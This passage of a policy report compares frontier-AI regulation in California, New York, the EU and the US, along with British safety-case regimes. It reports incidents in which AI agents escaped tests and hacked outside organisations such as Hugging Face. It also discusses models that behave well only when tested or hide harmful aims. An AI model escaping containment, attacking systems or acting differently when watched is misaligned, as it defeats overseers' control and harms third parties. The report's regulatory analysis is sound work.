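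The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The statute's definitions make this result unsurprising. Most types of critical safety incident it defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. No one is known to have been hurt, and even the $100 million in computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI is a tenth of the law's threshold for property damage. Deception by a model to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed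 to provoke it.

California has had to rely on other legal powers to pursue the matter. In October, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, accusing it of violating the Unfair Competition Law (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). A law meant to give officials early evidence about dangerous AI should have covered an event like this one.

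### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

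The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it also has two tiers, and large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

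The more important difference may be that New York has an agency that can add to the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The department could require plans to be more detailed or easier to compare, which would leave less room for phrases such as "where appropriate". The law isn't yet in force, so it is unclear how far the department will go.

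### What the European Union fixes and what it leaves open

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state's law. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. It sets no minimum revenue for developers. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model adequately against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

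The Act doesn't set out in detail how to do any of this. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

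Like SB 53, the Code has each developer write a plan, which it calls a Safety and Security Framework, but it leaves less to the developer's choice than SB 53 does.

| Subject | What the Act or the Code fixes | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The plan must cover at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation | Which further risks its model poses |
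| Tests | Evaluations must be rigorous, and independent outsiders must usually take part | Which tests to run and whom to invite |
| Acceptable risk | The developer must define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie and how large the margin is |
| Security | Safeguards must protect against outside criminals and disloyal staff, among others | Which attackers to add and, within limits, which safeguards to use |

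A and B could therefore still set different limits, but B would have to justify its limit of 1 in 1,000 to the Commission and couldn't leave outside testing to its managers' discretion.

The Code lets developers compare a new model with models already on the market, but on much stricter terms than most company frameworks. A developer can skip some duties, notably outside evaluation, if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the Code's full safety process. The developer must also know in detail how the reference model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The model that meets these conditions will usually be one of the developer's own earlier models. B couldn't use this rule to drop a safeguard by pointing to a reckless competitor,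 which helps to prevent risk creep.

### When the Commission disagrees

If B reports that the risks of its new model are acceptable, it can release the model without waiting for the Commission's approval, but the Commission can reject B's conclusion afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act in several steps.

1. It can demand documents and information from B.
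2. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require B to reduce that risk.
4. It can also require B to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

B can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding. If B ignores the Commission or breaks the Act intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. B can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

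Following the Code would help B, but by the Code's own terms it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can therefore object that B's plan is too lax, while California's Attorney General can only object that B left something out, misled people or didn't follow the plan. The Commission still starts from B's judgement and must find any serious problem itself, though it may have fewer experts than B.

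### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time against OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent both companies requests for information in October, after each disclosed that its models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

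The companies have a serious legal argument, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

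The text partly supports both sides. The exclusion is broad, but the Act also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from a model's "development", not just from its sale or use. The word "development" would add little if nothing before release counted. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase normally refers to a planned trial, and nobody planned for these agents to reach the internet.

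The Commission probably has a better case if the model was already on sale during the test, or if the company released it later and had promised under the Code to assess it throughout its development. It has a weaker case against an experimental model that was never released. If the companies' reading prevails, some of the most dangerous work in AI will fall outside the Act until a model is ready for customers.

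### Fines for a company with $50 billion in turnover

The three laws have very different maximum fines.

| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 3% |

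A company of this size takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. California would have to prove 1,500 violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to match the largest European fine.

If breaking its plan lets the company release a model a month early and earn an extra $500 million, a fine of $1 million won't deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. A fine of $1.5 billion will, provided the company thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of paying it. That condition is hard to meet, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. The company may worry more about regulators' power to withdraw a model. If a fifth of its turnover came from Europe, it could lose up to $10 billion a year.

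American fines alone are too small to change a decision about a valuable model, but a lawsuit by the state could still have some effect. It would embarrass the company and give its investors and insurers a reason to ask questions. The Attorney General might also bring other claims based on the same conduct.

### Company documents as drafts of the law

These laws borrow heavily from documents that developers wrote for themselves. In SB 53, California's legislature says the major developers have already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" and gives inconsistent reporting as its reason for making them compulsory. The EU Code has the same basic structure as Anthropic's 2023 policy. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois is the third state with such a law.

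This is the clearest case so far of one developer's practice becoming a legal duty for its rivals. Anthropic's practice became binding on them only when elected legislatures chose to adopt it, and they mostly adopted its form. A large developer covered by SB 53 must now have thresholds, but they can differ from Anthropic's.

SB 53 also gives the leading companies a little continuing influence. Each plan must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on a common test through their planned standards authority, B will have to explain publicly what it does about such practices, but it can decline to use the test.

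Critics of such laws fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the laws meant to control them to their own advantage. A leading developer that already has a safety team and a published framework can comply cheaply, while a challenger has to build both from scratch. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 0.02% of $50 billion in annual revenue but 1.7% of $600 million.

The exemptions are supposed to prevent this. SB 53 doesn't require a developer with $400 million in revenue to write a plan, and its reporting rules don't apply to developers that stay below 10²⁶ operations. The EU has no revenue exemption, but the Code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. These provisions protect most start-ups, but not a challenger whose revenue has just passed $500 million.

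Exempting developers with low sales also reduces safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models without having to write a safety plan. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that it may then need another law.

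The history of SB 53 fits better with capture by companies seeking fewer duties for themselves than with capture by companies seeking to burden their challengers. A draft from July 2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and withheld the assessments of internal use from the public, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. Companies that mainly wanted to burden their challengers would have had less reason to seek a weaker law.

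OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring better cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might be less able to absorb such costs.

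OpenAI's request for a common rule is consistent with both good and bad motives. OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to pay for safeguards it had already bought, but a common rule is also the obvious remedy for a careful company that fears being undercut. Monitoring dangerous tests is a sensible requirement whoever proposes it. Legislators should be more suspicious of a rule that names a particular company's method when other methods would work as well.

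Developers and regulators seem to recruit from the same small group of specialists, which is another possible source of bias. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. This doesn't show that any of them favoured a company.

### The charge that the rules are too weak

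Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", when catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The paper is right that the law lacks verification and sets no minimum standard of safety. But its description is slightly unfair, because the law also punishes a large developer that doesn't do what it said it would.

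Defenders of the law see its modest requirements as a strength. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the law for leaving room to experiment while giving the state the information it needs. This case was reasonable in 2025, but it is weaker after a year in which the state didn't receive a mandatory report about the best-known AI incident and several models reached capabilities that their own developers considered dangerous.

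California's government now seems to agree. In November its own review recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The review also called for independent testing at every stage of a model's development and for the power to order an emergency shutdown. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks the governor was wrong to choose the narrower law.

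On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1, which would revise SB 53. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would add evaluators who work inside each developer, add "actual enforcement" and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic had promised three months earlier to admit such evaluators voluntarily. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and rejects the charge of regulatory capture, because the main burdens would fall on frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

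Evaluators inside B could tell whether B follows its plan, but that wouldn't help much if the plan permits a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If the state set a baseline, A and B would have to meet the same minimum, and a public official would then have to decide from B's evidence whether B meets it.

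## A public regulator that accepts or refuses safety cases

British regulators have accepted or refused safety cases for oil platforms and nuclear reactors for decades. The operator writes the safety case and may not start until the regulator agrees that it is good enough.

### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The explosion and fires killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the next shift switched the pump on without knowing this. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and noticed little wrong.

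Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted all of them. He wanted each operator to write a safety case and submit it to the regulator, because a company that only follows detailed rules may never ask what could destroy its platform. He also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

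Regulations followed in 1992. Under the current version, the operator of a new production platform must submit its case at least six months before it starts production. The case has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show how the operator controls them. Specialist inspectors question the operator and ask for changes. If the regulator still refuses to accept the case, running the platform is a crime.

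The operator does most of the assessment because it knows the platform best. It finds the hazards, estimates the risks and chooses the safeguards, but the regulator decides whether to accept the safety case. After acceptance, the operator must follow the procedures in its case, review the case at least every five years and get a new acceptance before any material change. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer can weaken its safety plan and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

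### A reactor's computer controls

The nuclear industry offers a good example of what happens between the submission of a safety case and the regulator's decision. In 2007 the French companies EDF and Areva asked British regulators to assess a new reactor design, the UK EPR, and submitted a safety case for it.

In 2009 the inspectors objected to the reactor's computer controls. One group of systems ran the reactor in normal conditions and another was supposed to make it safe in an emergency, but the two were so closely connected that a single fault might affect both. French and Finnish regulators had the same concern. The inspectors told the companies that their argument that the two groups were independent had failed, and left them to design a solution. The companies added a backup safety system that did not rely on computers.

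In December 2011 the regulators gave the design interim acceptance but listed 31 issues the companies still had to resolve. A year later the regulators were satisfied and gave final acceptance. EDF also needed a site licence to build the reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can stop the project at later stages, for example before fuel goes into the reactor.

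ONR publishes the principles its inspectors use, including numerical targets. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, it expects a new site to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100,000. Inspectors needn't press for further improvements once the risk is below 1 in 10 million. Developer A's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a mass-casualty disaster was the stricter of the two in the earlier examples, but it is ten times higher than ONR's target for a new nuclear site.

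### How a safety case became paperwork

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The defence company BAE Systems had written a safety case for the fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it the year before.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" while presenting the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Everybody involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated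 the safety case as a formality.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by the people who operate the equipment instead of consultants. He suggested calling them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers rather than defend a conclusion. He also recommended an independent airworthiness authority, because the ministry had been accepting cases for its own aircraft. The ministry set one up in 2010.

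The engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them. She also found little research showing that safety cases reduce accidents. An AI developer may have the same bias if its earlier models have caused no disaster. A regulator can counter this bias by paying a second team to argue that the model is unsafe, but only if the regulator's own staff read both arguments closely.

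### What an AI regulator would have to decide

A law that brought this system to AI would first have to specify who submits a case, most naturally the company that trains the model and controls its weights. A threshold based on computing power or tested ability would cover a well-funded start-up with no customers, which a revenue threshold would miss. If the company plans to publish the weights, its case has to hold even after users remove the safeguards, because the company won't control how they run the model.

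Deciding when a regulator should review a safety case is harder for AI than for oil platforms. An oil platform can do little harm before it starts production, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. A regulator that examined models only just before release would have had no authority over that test. The nuclear practice of stopping for approval at several stages fits AI better.

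| Stage | What the developer would have to show | Evidence it could have by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | It can keep the weights secure and contain the model during training | Security tests, and forecasts from smaller models |
| Before wide internal use | The model won't escape, sabotage research or misuse the company's computers | Tests of the model itself and records of its behaviour in training |
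| Before release | Customers and criminals can't use it to cause a catastrophe | Tests of the model with and without its safeguards |

At the first stage, the regulator would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet, so it could reasonably check security and containment then and assess the model's abilities later.

An assessor would need at least the access METR has had at Anthropic, including training records and the right to question staff. It would also need the model without its filters, because a filter can hide an ability that a determined attacker would recover. British law lets safety inspectors enter premises and demand documents. Similar powers would also ease the conflict over secrecy, because a regulator could read evidence in confidence and publish only its conclusion. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from a public report so that other developers couldn't use it.

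The next choice is how sure the regulator has to be. Imagine that the state sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and that developer B's model carries a risk of 1 in 3,000. B adds safeguards that would cut the risk to 1 in 20,000 if they work. B can show that they probably work, but the evidence leaves a 20% chance that they do nothing. The average risk is then

0.8 × 1/20,000 + 0.2 × 1/3,000 ≈ 1/9,400.

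| Standard of proof | Decision on B's model |
|---|---|
| The risk is more likely than not below the limit | Accept |
| The average risk, allowing for doubt, is below the limit | Refuse, narrowly |
| The developer is 95% sure that the risk is below the limit | Refuse |

Under the second standard, B could win acceptance without changing the model if it gathered enough extra evidence to raise its justified confidence from 80% to 83%. This gives B a commercial reason to pay for better tests. It has no such reason when it judges its own case.

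British law also makes operators reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", even when those risks are already below the upper limit. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the earlier negligence example, a filter cost $20 million a year and a sceptical expert thought it would save only $10 million. A court using Learned Hand's formula would excuse B for leaving it out, but a regulator that treated costs of up to three times the benefit as proportionate would make B install it. British law sets no fixed multiple, so inspectors have to use judgement.

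B must also be able to appeal against a refusal, ideally to a tribunal with technical members that can decide within weeks, while the model stays where it is. If the regulator accepts B's case, A may have found a real flaw in it, but A also profits from every week that B waits. It would be safer to let A submit evidence to the regulator and reserve appeals for B and for people whom the model might harm.

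### How one decision reaches the next applicant

Developer A applies first, with a model that can break into well-defended networks. The regulator accepts A's safety case because A filters hacking requests and has shown that attackers rarely get past the filter. The acceptance covers only that model and places no duty on Developer B.

The regulator then consults the industry and the public and issues a general principle that any developer of a model with this ability must either block hacking requests at least as reliably as A does or show that another safeguard reduces the risk as much. When B applies with no filter and no alternative, the regulator refuses the application, holding B to a standard that began in A's safety case.

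HSE does something similar with what it calls "good practice". When it judges that a way of controlling a risk satisfies the law, its inspectors expect other companies facing the same risk to adopt it or show that their own method is as good. A company can therefore raise the standard for its competitors by inventing a practical safeguard, but only if HSE recognises it. The regulator can also reject the parts of A's practice that merely suit A, and it can describe the required result without disclosing A's methods.

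The principle has force because the regulator must treat developers equally. If it later accepts a model from developer C with a much weaker filter, B can demand an explanation. American courts set aside decisions that treat similar cases differently without a good reason, and the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge and justify the change. The regulator can still tighten the standard as attackers improve, provided it does so for everyone.

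A still gains some influence by going first, because the regulator's staff will have learned the subject partly from A's documents. The regulator can limit this advantage, but not remove it, by consulting before it issues a principle and by accepting other safeguards that work as well.

### Amodei's five principles

Some developers now ask for a regulator of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law that included mandatory audits. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that qualified third parties would test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that a government agency could block or withdraw a model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared this to the inspections aircraft have to pass. He wrote that a release that doesn't meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO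 says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Amodei had been more cautious before. In the same June essay, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law would probably have been burdensome and ineffective. By 2026 he thought transparency laws were no longer enough.

His November essay sets out five principles for legislation. The table follows the accounts in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

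| Principle | What the law would require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | How much risk is acceptable |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or third parties they license, including simulated attacks to steal the weights. The government could block releases, training and internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable | Who has to prove that the risk is unacceptable, or that it isn't |
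| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders who check safety practices | What happens when they disagree with the company |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | For example, a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve future models | How long to wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry, with no passing of certain thresholds unless safety and security improve too | Where the thresholds lie |

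Amodei's second principle, which would let the government block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk", comes closest to the British system. Read literally, though, it would require officials to show that the danger is too great, whereas a British operator has to show that it isn't. This difference matters when the evidence is unclear. B's model, with its 20% chance of useless safeguards, might go ahead under Amodei's rule but have to wait under the British one. The fifth principle is closer to the British rule on this point, because a developer would need to show better safety before passing a threshold.

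Amodei wants any blocking decision to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He adds, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability for careless harm. Under that rule, a victim could still sue over a model that the regulator had accepted.

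He wants a law because, as he argued in a passage quoted by Stanton, a single careless company can endanger everyone even if most developers are careful. This problem has defeated every voluntary arrangement so far. Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it has put off training its next model from November to January. Within hours of the essay's publication, OpenAI's chief executive and president published a similar call for companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing successive capability thresholds. They said OpenAI had also delayed its next flagship model. Either company can reverse its delays at any time.

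### What US government testing requires

In late 2026 no federal law obliges a developer to submit a model for testing before release. Two voluntary arrangements exist.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to test their models before release for national security risks, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CAISI can't compel a developer to take part or stop a release. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise funding for it, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

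President Trump created the second arrangement on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

1. Officials develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
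3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or any requirement for approval before release. It gives officials time to examine a model but no power to refuse it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow and that 30 days might be too short.

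Officials turned the order into a detailed framework, which they discussed with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration still hadn't released it. Outsiders know about its contents only through leaks. Nolan describes a framework that covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that officials hadn't clearly defined either phrase. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which their own staff may have only limited access to it. A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, conducts the review.

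The framework appears to exempt models with open weights, such as Moonshot's, whose safeguards anyone can remove. Its standard is also secret, unlike HSE's published principles, so developer B cannot learn from the government's response to developer A, nobody can check whether officials treated the two alike, and the public can't tell what a favourable review means.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department nevertheless told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish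 the directive. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes this as a move towards the licensing system that the order had just ruled out. The directive was binding, but it came after the models' release, applied to one company and gave other developers no standard to follow.

### What outside reviewers have changed so far

Voluntary reviews suggest what an outside assessor can add. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous they might become if criminals retrained them, and asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI ran new analyses and corrected its report, acting on 11 of the recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It alone decided what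 to do about the other three.

In 2025 Anthropic made several revisions to its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, after comments from METR and an internal review team. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought parts of the argument were weak. In 2026 METR reviewed a later risk report and again accepted the overall conclusion, but judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

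These reviewers improved the evidence and corrected particular claims, but they mostly left the main verdict alone. The developers may have judged the risk correctly, or they may have invited reviewers to look at the cases they were likely to win. Either way, no reviewer could have prevented a release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) complain mainly that, under current oversight, outside evaluators can ask questions, warn and publish but can't stop anything. They propose a supervisor with that power, which they would not trust until somebody had used it or tested it under independent observation.

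### Can anyone make the case?

A regulator with real power might find no safety case it can honestly accept, because developers can't yet explain in detail why their models behave as they do, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

Testing alone can't prove that a very rare failure is rare enough. To be 95% sure that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 realistic, independent trials without a failure. No one can run that many realistic trials of a global catastrophe, so a developer must combine evidence about separate steps, and each step adds doubt. If the best available tests leave a 3% chance that a model is hiding harmful aims, and the regulator will tolerate a 0.25% chance of disaster, the remaining safeguards must stop such a model at least 11 times out of 12. The developer would have to prove that they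 can, even though the model may be better at hacking than its guards.

A safety case for a very capable model would also have to show that a hostile government couldn't steal the weights, and RAND doesn't think anyone can yet provide that level of security.

Supporters of prior approval can answer that a missing safety case is a reason to refuse approval, not to abolish the regulator. A company that can't show its reactor is safe isn't allowed to run it. This argument is sound, but an honest regulator applying a strict limit might halt the most advanced work for years. Politicians who don't want this will press the regulator to accept weak cases, and the public will then trust a certificate that is little evidence of safety, as the Ministry of Defence trusted the Nimrod's safety case.

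It would be better for a regulator to match the evidence it demands to the claim a developer makes. A developer can show that a model's filter resists known attacks, or that a test environment has no route to the internet, without proving that the model is safe in every respect. OpenAI's agents found such a route in 2026, and a competent inspector might have found it first. A regulator could enforce narrow requirements like these now. For models that could automate AI research or escape human control, the law should state how much remaining doubt is acceptable. Legislators would then be responsible for that choice, which developers currently make for everybody.

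### Staff, access and delay

The centre that now tests models for the US government is in poor shape to do more. Renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Even well-staffed assessors may struggle, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko (2026) notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

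The regulator would find it easier to raise money than to hire qualified assessors. If twelve developers each submit four models a year, and ten people spend two months on each model, the regulator needs 80 full-time assessors. At $400,000 a year each, to compete with industry salaries, they would cost $32 million, or about $670,000 per model. HSE and ONR already charge operators for their assessments, and a frontier developer could easily afford this. The harder task would be finding 80 people who understand the models and don't already work for the companies. The regulator could use licensed private testers for some of the work.

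A five-year review, like that of a reactor design, would be absurd for software that its developer may replace within months. Even a two-month approval process would cost a company $1 billion if its model earns $500 million a month. It would also delay benefits, including tools that defend computers against attack. But part of the company's loss comes from competitors getting ahead, and this part shrinks if they have to wait too. Anthropic has just chosen to delay a model by at least six weeks, so a company can evidently survive a wait of that length.

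A regulator could shorten the queue by adapting a rule from the offshore system, where an operator needs a new acceptance only for a material change. It could accept a case for a family of models within stated limits, and examine a new version only if its abilities exceed those limits or its safeguards change. This would depend on the developer reporting honestly whether a model is within the limits, so inspectors would have to check a sample.

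If the law treats a missed deadline as acceptance, an overworked agency will approve dangerous models by default, but if it treats one as refusal, the agency can block a company without giving a reason. The law could instead require a written decision by a fixed date and let the developer ask a court to order one if the agency misses that date.

### A regulator under political control

A regulator that can refuse a model can also punish a company that has annoyed the president or favour one that has pleased him. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that officials at the renamed centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the August framework to Nolan as a "behind-closed-doors de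 facto licensing regime".

This kind of abuse can happen without a licensing law, as the Anthropic directive shows. Officials used powers written for another purpose to stop two models, and they published no reasons. Whether or not they were right about the danger, a law that named the decision-maker, the standard and the route of appeal would have constrained them more.

Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give a civilian agency this role. She argues that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. Cullen's reason for moving offshore safety out of the Department of Energy also applies here, since an administration committed to winning the AI race has an interest in approving American models quickly. A separate agency whose head serves a fixed term would be more independent of that aim, though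 presidents have claimed wide powers to dismiss such officials.

Appeals protect a company from an unfair refusal much better than they protect the public from an unfair acceptance, because a developer whose case is accepted has no reason to appeal. The agency should therefore have to publish its reasons for accepting a case as well as for refusing one, and let people the model could harm challenge the decision.

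## Private standard-setters and inspectors given public powers

Most of the people who could assess frontier models work for private companies or small research groups, and a public regulator would struggle to hire enough of them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the models' risks or judging developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

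Governments can instead lend some of their power to private experts. A legislature can write a private body's standard into law. An agency can supervise an industry body that every firm has to join. A government can also license competing private inspectors and require or encourage companies to hire one.

### A boiler code that became law

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts soon wrote safety rules for boilers and other states wrote different ones, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a common code in 1915.

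The boiler code bound nobody until governments adopted it, as almost every American state now has. Engineers write the code, the state makes it law, and inspectors who work for the state or for insurers check the boilers. The state can then order the owner of an unsafe boiler to shut it down.

This method works less well when the technology changes quickly. If Congress adopted the 2026 edition of an AI testing standard, the law might be out of date by 2027. If it adopted whatever edition was current, a private committee could change the law without any public decision, and some state courts have refused to allow this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids both problems by reviewing new editions of ASME's code for nuclear plants and adopting them with its own conditions.

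Giving a private standard legal force also gives companies more reason to manipulate it. In the *Hydrolevel* case, a manufacturer used its position on an ASME committee to cast doubt on a competitor's product. This did so much damage partly because customers had to follow the code.

### How FINRA gets its power

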